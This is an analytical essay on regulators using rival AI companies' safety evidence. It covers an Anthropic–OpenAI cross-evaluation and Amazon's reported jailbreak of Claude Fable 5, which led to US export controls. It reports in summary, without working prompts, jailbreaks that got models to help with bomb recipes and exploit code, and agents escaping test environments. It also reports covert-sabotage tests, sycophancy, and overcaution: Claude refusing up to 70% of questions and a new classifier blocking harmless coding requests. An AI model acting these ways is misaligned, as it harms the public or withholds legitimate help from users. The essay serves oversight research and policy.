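Few people can review a frontier model well, and many of them work for companies that build one. Those companies also have the computing power to test a rival's model at scale. Nobody needs to pay them to look for faults, because a rival's delay can bring them customers. According to CNA, Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, argued in July 2026 that rival developers are better placed than governments to spot technical risks.

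The same commercial motive makes a competitor's evidence less trustworthy. A company that gains from a rival's trouble may exaggerate a small flaw or report only the tests that the rival's model failed. It may also keep quiet about faults that its own model shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had agents escape from test environments, so if either had reported the other's escapes, it would have invited questions about its own. A company with early access to a rival's model can also learn what the model does well and roughly when it will launch. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for AI developers that agree to slow down together, lists trade secrets among the legal risks.

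### The economics of biased sources

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between people who care about the outcome brings out all the relevant facts. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it.

A sophisticated regulator may not need a competitor's evidence. Suppose a developer has a record of how long experts took to jailbreak its model, which could be 1, 5 or 20 days. The regulator knows that the record exists and assumes the worst if the developer won't show it. A developer whose model lasted 20 days will show the record. So will one whose model lasted 5 days, because the regulator would otherwise assume 1. Only a developer whose model lasted 1 day gains nothing by showing the record, so if a developer withholds it, the regulator can infer that the model lasted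 1 day.

This works only if the regulator knows what evidence to expect and what the developer wants it to believe. A regulator that has never heard of the jailbreak test won't notice that the result is missing. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally solve this problem, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A rival then has a reason to produce evidence against a faulty model that the regulator is about to approve, and the developer has a reason to produce evidence for a sound model that the regulator is about to block.

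*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines how to get people to look for evidence in the first place. It compares one neutral investigator with two advocates who each argue for one side. In the model, the authority can't see how hard anyone works and can reward people only according to its final decision.

Suppose an authority will release a model with temporary limits unless it gets evidence for blocking the model or for lifting the limits. If it gets both kinds of evidence, they cancel out and it keeps the limits. Each kind takes one search, which costs one unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. A neutral investigator earns a bonus if the authority departs from its default. The chance of that is:

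- 40% after searching for one kind of evidence
- 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% after searching for both kinds

The second search takes as much work as the first but raises the investigator's chance of earning the bonus by only eight percentage points, to 48%, because it may turn up evidence that cancels out what the investigator already has. To make the second search worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 units. At that bonus, the authority expects to pay 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 units for two units of work.

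The authority could instead hire one advocate for blocking and another for lifting the limits, and pay each only if its side wins. Each advocate wins 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time, so a bonus of about 4.2 units is enough to get each to search. The authority expects to pay two units in total, a third of what the neutral investigator cost. If searches succeeded more than half the time, a second search would lower the neutral investigator's chance of a bonus, so no bonus of this kind could get it to do both searches.

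A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends this work to contracts that reward people for the information they provide. It finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they act as advocates. A commercial rival is an extreme case because the regulator doesn't have to pay it anything.

A regulator can't control what a rival gains from submitting evidence. If it pays advocates bonuses, it can withhold them from one who wastes its time, but a rival profits from any delay to the developer, whether or not its evidence was good.

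### How well frontier AI fits the theory

The two theories suggest that a regulator can learn most from a rival when the regulator can verify the evidence, the rival and the developer have opposed interests, the rival has enough access to find the important faults, and the regulator is sceptical of both companies.

**Verifiable evidence.** Evidence of a jailbreak is close to fully verifiable because the competitor can hand over the exact prompts and another team can try them on the same model version. The developer may change its safeguards in the meantime, so the regulator needs to ask it to preserve that version. A claim that a model tends to deceive people is harder to verify because the result can depend heavily on the scenario and on who scores the answers.

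Verifiable evidence can also mislead. A rival might submit three jailbreaks that all work without disclosing that it needed 5,000 attempts to find them. The theory allows for such omissions, but the regulator has to ask how many attempts the rival made.

**Opposed interests.** Rivals compete for customers but may both want lenient rules. They also train their models in similar ways, so they often share faults. A regulator should expect rivals to report faults specific to one company more readily than faults that affect the whole industry, even though industry-wide faults may be more dangerous. Rivals can also have commercial ties. Amazon, whose report preceded the suspension of Fable 5, competes with Anthropic and is also one of its investors.

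Access is usually the weakest point of a competitor's evidence. Anyone can buy access to a released model, but a release decision depends on evidence gathered before release. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, share information about vulnerabilities and threats but not unreleased models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. A rival's evidence will therefore normally reach the regulator after launch.

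A regulator can work out what a commercial rival wants more easily than what evidence the rival should have, and the AI Office has only a few dozen safety staff. But scepticism doesn't always require much expertise. An official can ask whether the rival ran the same test on its own model, and be more sceptical of its evidence if it won't answer.

### What replication adds

How much a filing should change a regulator's mind depends on how often the rival files against sound models. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a serious fault, and a rival files against 90 of those 100.

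A careful rival also files against 10% of the 900 sound models, which is 90 false reports, so half of its filings are correct. An aggressive rival files against 60% of the sound models, which is 540 false reports, so only 90 of its 630 filings, or 14%, are correct.

Now suppose an independent team tries to reproduce each result. It succeeds for 95% of the real faults and, by mistake, for 5% of the false reports. For the aggressive rival, that leaves 85.5 real faults and 27 false ones on average:

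85.5 / (85.5 + 27) = 76%

| | Careful rival | Aggressive rival |
|---|---|---|
| Filings per 1,000 models | 180 | 630 |
| Chance of a serious fault after a filing | 50% | 14% |
| After one successful replication | 95% | 76% |
| After two independent successes | 99.7% | 98% |
| After one failed replication | 5% | 1% |

Before replication, the regulator's conclusion depends heavily on whether the rival is careful or aggressive. After one successful replication, a fault is more likely than not in both cases, and after two, the difference between the rivals hardly matters. This is because a filing from the careful rival multiplies the odds of a fault by 9 and one from the aggressive rival by only 1.5, while each successful replication multiplies them by 19, whoever filed the report. Even if a rival filed against every model, making its filings uninformative, one successful replication would raise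 the chance of a fault from 10% to 68%.

A rival with a bad motive still takes up more of the regulator's time. The regulator must run about two replications for every fault it confirms from the careful rival's reports, and more than seven for every fault it confirms from the aggressive rival's. An aggressive rival could therefore use up a small office's capacity even if officials never believed a false report. A sensible defence is to reject any filing that lacks the prompts, model version, settings and number of attempts, and to check filings from companies with a good record first.

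The calculation also depends on the second team not repeating the first team's mistakes. If a rival's testing software breaks the model's tools, a team that uses the same software will get the same false result. The second team should build its own test set-up from a description of the reported fault.

Replication can't show how much a flaw matters. A jailbreak may work every time and still unlock only information that is easy to find. Anthropic rated the jailbreak in Amazon's report as minor, and repeat tests can't settle whether that rating is right.

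### How a rival can submit evidence

A competitor has the right to complain under Article 89 of the AI Act only if it is a "downstream provider", a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties. According to ai-act-law.eu, a complaint must describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the company thinks the developer broke them.

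A company that sells a product built on a competitor's model could use this channel. A developer that uses only its own models probably couldn't use it against a rival. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone but excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. Such a developer can still write to the AI Office, but it has no formal right to complain.

A complaint under Article 89 must also allege a breach of the law, and a jailbreak isn't one in itself. The complainant has to argue that the jailbreak shows, for example, that the developer failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. This requirement probably screens out some trivial complaints, but it may discourage a company that has found a real danger and doesn't know what the developer did about it.

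Complainants have to identify themselves, so the Commission can consider their motives. It promises to handle complaints confidentially. That protects a small customer that depends on the developer for access, but it would also protect a large rival from public criticism if its complaint was baseless. The Commission could give the developer the technical details without naming the complainant, so the developer could respond.

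Informal contact with officials is faster and needs no legal standing. In the United States, a company can call someone it knows in government. But officials may hear only one side, keep no proper record and act before anyone repeats the test. Informal contact also benefits large, politically connected companies most. A written record of the evidence and of the company's financial interest would reduce these problems without slowing the first warning much.

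A rival can also report a flaw privately to the developer and allow time for a fix before publishing, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. This suits a rival that mainly wants the flaw fixed, though one that wants a public scandal gains less from it. But the developer might block the reported prompts, leave the underlying weakness in place and never tell the regulator. To prevent this, the rival could send the regulator the report at the same time, with an agreed date for checking the fix. If the flaw could cause serious harm immediately, the regulator shouldn't wait for that date.

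### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In mutual testing, companies agree in advance to examine each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in summer 2025 and published their results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Anthropic's models.

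Each company ran its in-house tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the same interfaces as ordinary software developers, with some external safety filters relaxed.

For its largest test, Anthropic had one version of Claude play the user in thousands of simulated conversations. Another version scored the answers, almost always without being told which model had written them. OpenAI concentrated on four areas: conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and scheming.

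| | Anthropic on OpenAI's models | OpenAI on Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Better than or equal to its own | o3 was as well aligned as the Claude models or better overall | Claude was the best at following system instructions when a user's request conflicted with them |
| Worse than its own | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests | Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini |
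| Mixed or shared | Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning too eager to agree with users | Claude refused up to 70% of questions in the hallucination tests, which avoided errors but made it less useful |

The most serious finding was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 provided detailed help with tasks such as writing recipes for improvised bombs, often after a simple direct request. Anthropic's auditor had given them background instructions that encouraged cooperation. OpenAI replied that the findings on misuse broadly matched its existing priorities, and that its new model, GPT-5, had improved. The exercise may therefore have mostly confirmed a weakness OpenAI already knew about.

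Both companies published results that favoured their competitor. Those results deserve more trust than the unfavourable ones, because neither company had a commercial reason to invent them. But neither was trying to stop a release, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. They might have behaved differently if a launch had been at stake.

The technical problems matter just as much to regulators. Anthropic built its test software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of all conversations. In a separate test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to capability, as limited by software that discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's models between steps. This set-up may have made OpenAI's models look less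 dangerous than they were.

In one jailbreak test, OpenAI's automatic grader made errors that counted against Claude, which matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for them. A hostile competitor could have sent the uncorrected scores to a regulator without inventing anything. An independent team would probably have found the errors by reading the answers, but not by running the same grader again.

Tests designed for one company's models may also miss faults in another's. Some of the prompts OpenAI used to test Claude came from earlier attacks on OpenAI's own models. Claude did well, but an attacker who had studied Claude might have found weaknesses that those prompts missed. Both companies warned against exact comparisons for reasons like these.

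Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. It preferred to publish its tests so that anyone could run them. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standard software, and thought CAISI and UK AISI could help provide it. Published tests would help regulators more than occasional joint projects, since a public body could run the same test on every company's model. But developers can train their models to pass a published test, so the public body would also need some private ones.

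### Musk's proposals

Musk has twice proposed making mutual testing a routine part of releases. In an interview with *The Economist* published on 23 July 2026, he suggested that leading developers talk every few weeks about safety and give competitors a week or two to examine new models before launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying that "competitors can keep each other honest". Under his proposal, the government would act only if a company failed to deal with a serious concern.

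Musk was more specific on 14 September, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) reported his proposal that each company run its safety tests on all the others' models. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies. He accepted that the method was imperfect but said it would make finding problems far more likely. StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze* reported that he also thought companies could start quickly and that China would probably agree.

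Two weeks would be an improvement for some outside testers, since UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several teams with different methods should also find more problems than a single team would. But with eight or nine companies, each release would need seven or eight reviews, one from every competitor, and one release from each company would need 56 to 72 reviews in total. A shared set of tests, with each reviewer adding a few of its own, would avoid much of the repetition.

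The bigger weakness in Musk's plan is the government's role. He doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can tell whether a model is ready for release, yet his plan has officials step in when a developer and its rivals disagree about a serious risk. They would need the expertise to decide who was right, or a neutral laboratory to repeat the test. For example, Musk has fought OpenAI in court over its move away from non-profit status, so OpenAI could easily dismiss a warning from xAI as part of that dispute, even if the warning was correct.

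xAI's rivals had not accepted the plan when Musk repeated it in September, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. The same report quotes Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, as calling the private sector "the right place" to address concerns about AI. That fits Musk's preference for little government involvement, but it isn't an endorsement of testing by rivals.

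Other AI leaders preferred reviewers who don't sell competing models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in July Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Amodei's September plan relied on embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI said it had worked with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). But after signing the White House Accord, OpenAI gave deep access to four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

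These arrangements are better suited to work that needs internal records, which no company will readily show a competitor. Rivals could still add tests that run through an ordinary interface while the model stays on the developer's own computers.

### When rivals go easy on each other

Mutual testing could also make rivals too lenient. A company that exposes a competitor's fault may later face a harsh review of its own model. If both companies understand this, they may report small problems to look diligent and leave out the ones that would delay a launch, even without a secret agreement.

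Repetition strengthens the temptation. Suppose a damaging report would bring the reviewer a one-off gain *G*, but the other company would retaliate in every later round at a cost of *L* each time. If the chance of another round is always *p*, the reviewer can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) more rounds. Staying silent pays when:

*G* < *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the reviewer expects nine more. The reviewer then does better to stay silent unless the report is worth more than nine times the harm from one retaliation. A one-off review removes this reason for silence because there are no later rounds.

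Milgrom and Roberts's argument for competition depends on opposed interests, which this kind of collusion removes. Adding reviewers makes this harder, because each has to trust all the others to stay silent, but a small group of companies that meet every few weeks could still collude. Random assignment, planted flaws and repeat checks would help, as they would with paid auditors. A regulator could also accept reports from people outside the group, such as academics, who have no model of their own to protect.

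Cooperation between rivals also raises questions under competition law. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly responded favourably to Amodei's essay on 12 September. Such statements are weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract or private messages would be, and no court has yet ruled on the claim.

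Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs say they don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Amodei had raised the legal risk and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman answered that companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting work.

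Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow down as competitors agreeing to restrict output or innovation, which US antitrust law may prohibit. Existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection. Testing each other's models is different from agreeing to slow down, and sharing jailbreak results seems less risky than discussing launch dates. The legal risk would probably grow if companies promised not to release a model until their competitors approved it. Competitors can avoid much of that risk by sending their findings to the developer and the regulator and letting those two decide whether to release the model.

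## What happened when Amazon reported a flaw in Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026 Amazon told Anthropic and the US government that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. About a day after officials heard this, nobody could use the model. The dates are well documented, but much of what happened in private is known only from unnamed sources.

| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
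| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | Company announcement |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells officials about the finding | Unnamed sources; Amazon won't discuss it |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. in Washington | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control directive from the Commerce Department | Anthropic's statement; journalists obtained the letter |
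| 12 June, by about 10 p.m. | Users worldwide lose access to both models | Anthropic's statement; the hour comes from press reports |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic's statement |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models | Anthropic's statement; a second letter |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic's statement |

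### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Anthropic told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5, and the government didn't object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon's researchers tested the model in the days after its launch.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest account of what came next, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the flaw. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models worried him. The sources for these calls are two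 people familiar with Amazon, so this is largely Amazon's side of the story.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios, which doesn't name them or describe their evidence. Their calls would have greatly strengthened Amazon's report if they had tested Fable 5 themselves, but added almost nothing if they were only repeating it. Some of them may compete with Anthropic.

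The government and Anthropic give different accounts of 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. in which the caller cited a "national security threat", gave no details and set the 90-minute limit. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a claim by David Sacks, a White House adviser, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic probably couldn't have retrained and tested a safeguard in 90 minutes, so in practice it was being asked to withdraw the model.

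The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### Did Amazon refute Anthropic's safety claim?

Amazon's report isn't public. Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fable 5's safeguards normally block this kind of work.

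Anthropic claimed that thousands of hours of testing before launch, including by the US government and UK AISI, had produced no universal jailbreak. Amazon's finding doesn't refute that claim, because it came after the testing and nothing reported about it suggests that the method was universal.

The finding did more to weaken a claim about marginal risk in Anthropic's system card, that Fable 5 gives hackers no more help than the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic based the claim on its capability tests, in which the classifiers consistently caught cyber tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8. Amazon found requests that the classifiers missed, so Fable 5 answered them. This doesn't disprove the claim, because those answers may still be no better than Opus 4.8's.

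Anthropic's later tests suggest that other models could have given Amazon the same answers. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but other laboratories could repeat them if they had Amazon's report.

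However, the tests only cover flaws that weaker models can find, so they don't show the most an attacker could get from Fable 5 with Amazon's method. To measure that, a tester would have to use the method on problems that Opus 4.8 can't solve but Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, can.

Anthropic already has problems that Mythos 5 can solve and Opus 4.8 can't. In one of its own tests, models looked for new flaws at about 830 entry points in open-source software. Mythos 5 caused at least a memory crash at 80.0% of them and Opus 4.8 at 61.5%. So Mythos 5 succeeded where Opus 4.8 failed on at least 18.5% of the entry points, or about 150. If Fable 5 could solve many of those with the bypass, the claim of no extra help would be false. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed no capability unique to its Mythos models, but its account of the later tests doesn't report how Fable 5 did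 on problems like these with the bypass.

### What the officials believed

According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks described the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and should have fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

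In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic called the finding narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It said withdrawing models over flaws like this would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. The company had a point, since no developer has shown that its safeguards can resist every jailbreak, but it was again judging its own product.

Officials may also have had reasons that had little to do with Amazon. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. According to the Post, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more after the government approved the list. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied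 any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm's access when the government asked.

The scope of the directive suggests that concerns about access mattered. It covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to its partners with the cyber safeguards already off. A way around Fable 5's safeguards gives those partners nothing they didn't already have, so Amazon's finding can't by itself explain the restriction on Mythos 5, though concerns about who had access to it could.

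Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's method. Such use would have made the case for acting at once much stronger. But Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks, as Nolan notes.

The best on-record evidence from the government is July testimony to a House committee by Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre.

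CAISI hasn't published an evaluation that supports the directive. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with a shutdown over weak safeguards, but it's Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, which CAISI may have reached only after 12 June.

### Moussouris's assessment

Anthropic sent the report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

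Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* argues that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and that the model had done what it should. Defenders need to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair. According to the paper, nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

She also says the researchers used both software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only known flaws. The difference matters a little because a model's training data may have included descriptions of known flaws, but the model has to find planted ones itself.

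Moussouris is well qualified. She helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. But Anthropic chose her, and may have done so because it expected to like her views. Even if the requests were defensive, as she argued, the answers could still have been dangerous, since an attacker can send the same requests.

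The administration's reported objection to her was political. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, relays an Axios report that officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have made the dispute worse. Neither point is an argument against her analysis. A better response would have been to give the report on the flaw to a second expert chosen by neither Anthropic nor the White House.

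About 100 security professionals, including people at Nvidia, Adobe and Google, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter is good evidence that security staff already used other models for similar work, but much weaker evidence about Amazon's finding because, as Moussouris notes, her fellow signatories hadn't read the report.

### Amazon's interests

Amazon stood to gain from Anthropic's success in several ways. It has invested at least $13 billion in the company since 2023, and that stake is probably worth far more now that investors value Anthropic at $965 billion. It supplies computing power to Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, AWS. It was also one of the first companies to get access to Mythos, which it could use to find flaws in its own software.

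Amazon also develops its own models, called Nova, and sells them to some of the same customers. A suspension of Fable 5 could send some business to Nova, but it would also cost AWS sales of Fable 5 and lower the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic, less than two weeks after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. On balance, Amazon probably had more to lose than to gain. As a cloud provider, it also had a legitimate reason to worry about cyberattacks, which could hit its own systems and its customers'.

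Reports differ on whether Amazon volunteered the finding. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy brought it up himself, but an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of such discussions, which fits either account. It's also unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards. If officials had asked for the test, it would be less likely that Amazon planned to harm Anthropic, because Amazon wouldn't have chosen the timing.

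Public evidence does not establish that Amazon had a strategic motive. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Jassy reportedly said that other companies' models worried him as well, which makes it less likely that he was singling out Anthropic. But these details come from Amazon's side. Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew how bad relations between Anthropic and the administration were, so he could have expected a strong reaction, though that doesn't mean he wanted one.

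Better evidence would show when Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw, how long it allowed for a fix, and how Nova performed on the same test. Moussouris mentions only Anthropic's models when she describes the test. If Amazon tested no other models, officials couldn't have learned from its report whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

### The new classifier and its costs

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it stops the specific method in over 99% of cases. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts would give its monitoring more chances to detect them.

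The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more. If it wrongly blocked one extra request in a thousand, a programmer who sent 200 a day would have an extra request blocked about once a week. Users were already frustrated at launch. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, a researcher at IBM complained that Fable 5 wouldn't even read a blog post with some connection to security.

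It's doubtful that the fix improved safety much. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find every vulnerability in Amazon's report. If Anthropic is right that the bypass didn't let users find anything more, the fix mostly moves the same work to an older model. The fix matters much more if the bypass could also have let users find flaws that only the stronger model can find, but the published tests don't show whether it could.

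Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the reported method, but doing so made the model less useful to defenders, much as she had expected.

The government wanted commitments from Anthropic as well as a classifier. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in his letter of 30 June, cited Anthropic's pledge to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Because the controls ended in a negotiated deal, their removal doesn't show that the original concern was mistaken. Anthropic's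 decision to block the method also doesn't show that the method was dangerous.

Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Although the formal controls had ended, only a group of approved US organisations could use it on 1 July, and Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its other partners.

### Can export controls cover the use of a model?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, this letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military-intelligence use.

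Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the legal framework plausible on its face. Export law covers technical information as well as goods, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. A model's weights fit this framework best. But users of Fable 5 never receive the weights; they send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. Export controls haven't traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software remotely. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that the law already covered it.

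The government could argue that some of the answers are controlled technology, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter didn't identify any such answers and instead imposed the licence requirement on the models. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech, which could give a developer another argument. The dispute ended in negotiation, so these questions remain open.

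Export control was also a poor fit for the danger. The directive restricted only foreigners, but Americans can misuse a jailbreak just as easily. Everyone lost access to the model because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If it had been able to check nationality, American criminals could have kept using the jailbreak, while some of the employees best placed to fix it might have lost access to the model.

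### What the procedure lacked

The government thought the bypass was dangerous, while Anthropic thought it was narrow and minor. The procedure the government used did little to show which was right:

- **No published severity standard.** Officials never said publicly how dangerous a bypass must be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic's system card had disclosed at launch that UK AISI could get help with some malicious multi-step tasks. That was arguably worse than what Amazon found, and it hadn't led to a directive.
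- **No known replication before the directive.** Kessler said the government made its own assessment, but it hasn't published one or said whether anyone repeated Amazon's test. Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence together over the following two weeks.
- **No published reasons.** Anthropic said that the letter didn't explain the security concern and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. Just Security noted at the time that the government had published neither the directive nor its reasons.
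- **Little chance to reply.** Anthropic did argue its case in calls that day, but in its account it had no details of the threat when the 90 minutes began.
- **No deadline.** The licence requirement applied until the department sent another letter. Anthropic could apply for licences, but the letter set no date by which officials had to justify keeping the controls.

Kessler told Congress that the directive hadn't gone through a multi-agency review and that the law didn't require one. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well as the Commerce Department. A review by officials outside Commerce would have been useful because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic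 was challenging that label in court. Sacks denied that the dispute and the directive were connected. Without published reasons for the directive, outsiders can't tell whether it was retaliation.

### The case for acting fast

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out a serious argument for what the government did. If officials believed that the bypass gave foreigners access to dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and judge the technical merits later, because a company can switch a model back on but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. If Amazon's researchers could find the method within days of the launch, hostile hackers might have found it too, and a long written procedure would have given them more time.

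But a shutdown also creates security risks. Mythos 5's partners were using it to find and repair flaws in important software, and they lost access to it for at least two weeks. Meanwhile, attackers could use other models, including some Chinese ones outside American export controls.

Urgency is also a much better justification for the first day of a shutdown than for the second week. On 12 June Anthropic was already saying that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. A government laboratory with Amazon's report could probably have checked this claim within a day or two. If it was true, there would have been much less reason for urgency, unless officials had evidence that the bypass could do more. If it was false, the government would have had a much stronger case for keeping the model offline.

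The directive stayed in force for 18 days. Some of that time went into building and testing the new classifier, which was reasonable if the bypass was dangerous. But the government never published evidence that it was, and Anthropic's customers had to wait for the fix either way.

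## How have competitors used regulatory filings to delay rivals?

No public evidence shows that an AI company has gone to a regulator mainly to delay a rival. The tactic is much better documented in the US drug industry, where makers of brand-name drugs have often asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep cheaper copies off the market. Both the agency and outside researchers have counted these requests and their outcomes.

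### Why a weak filing can pay

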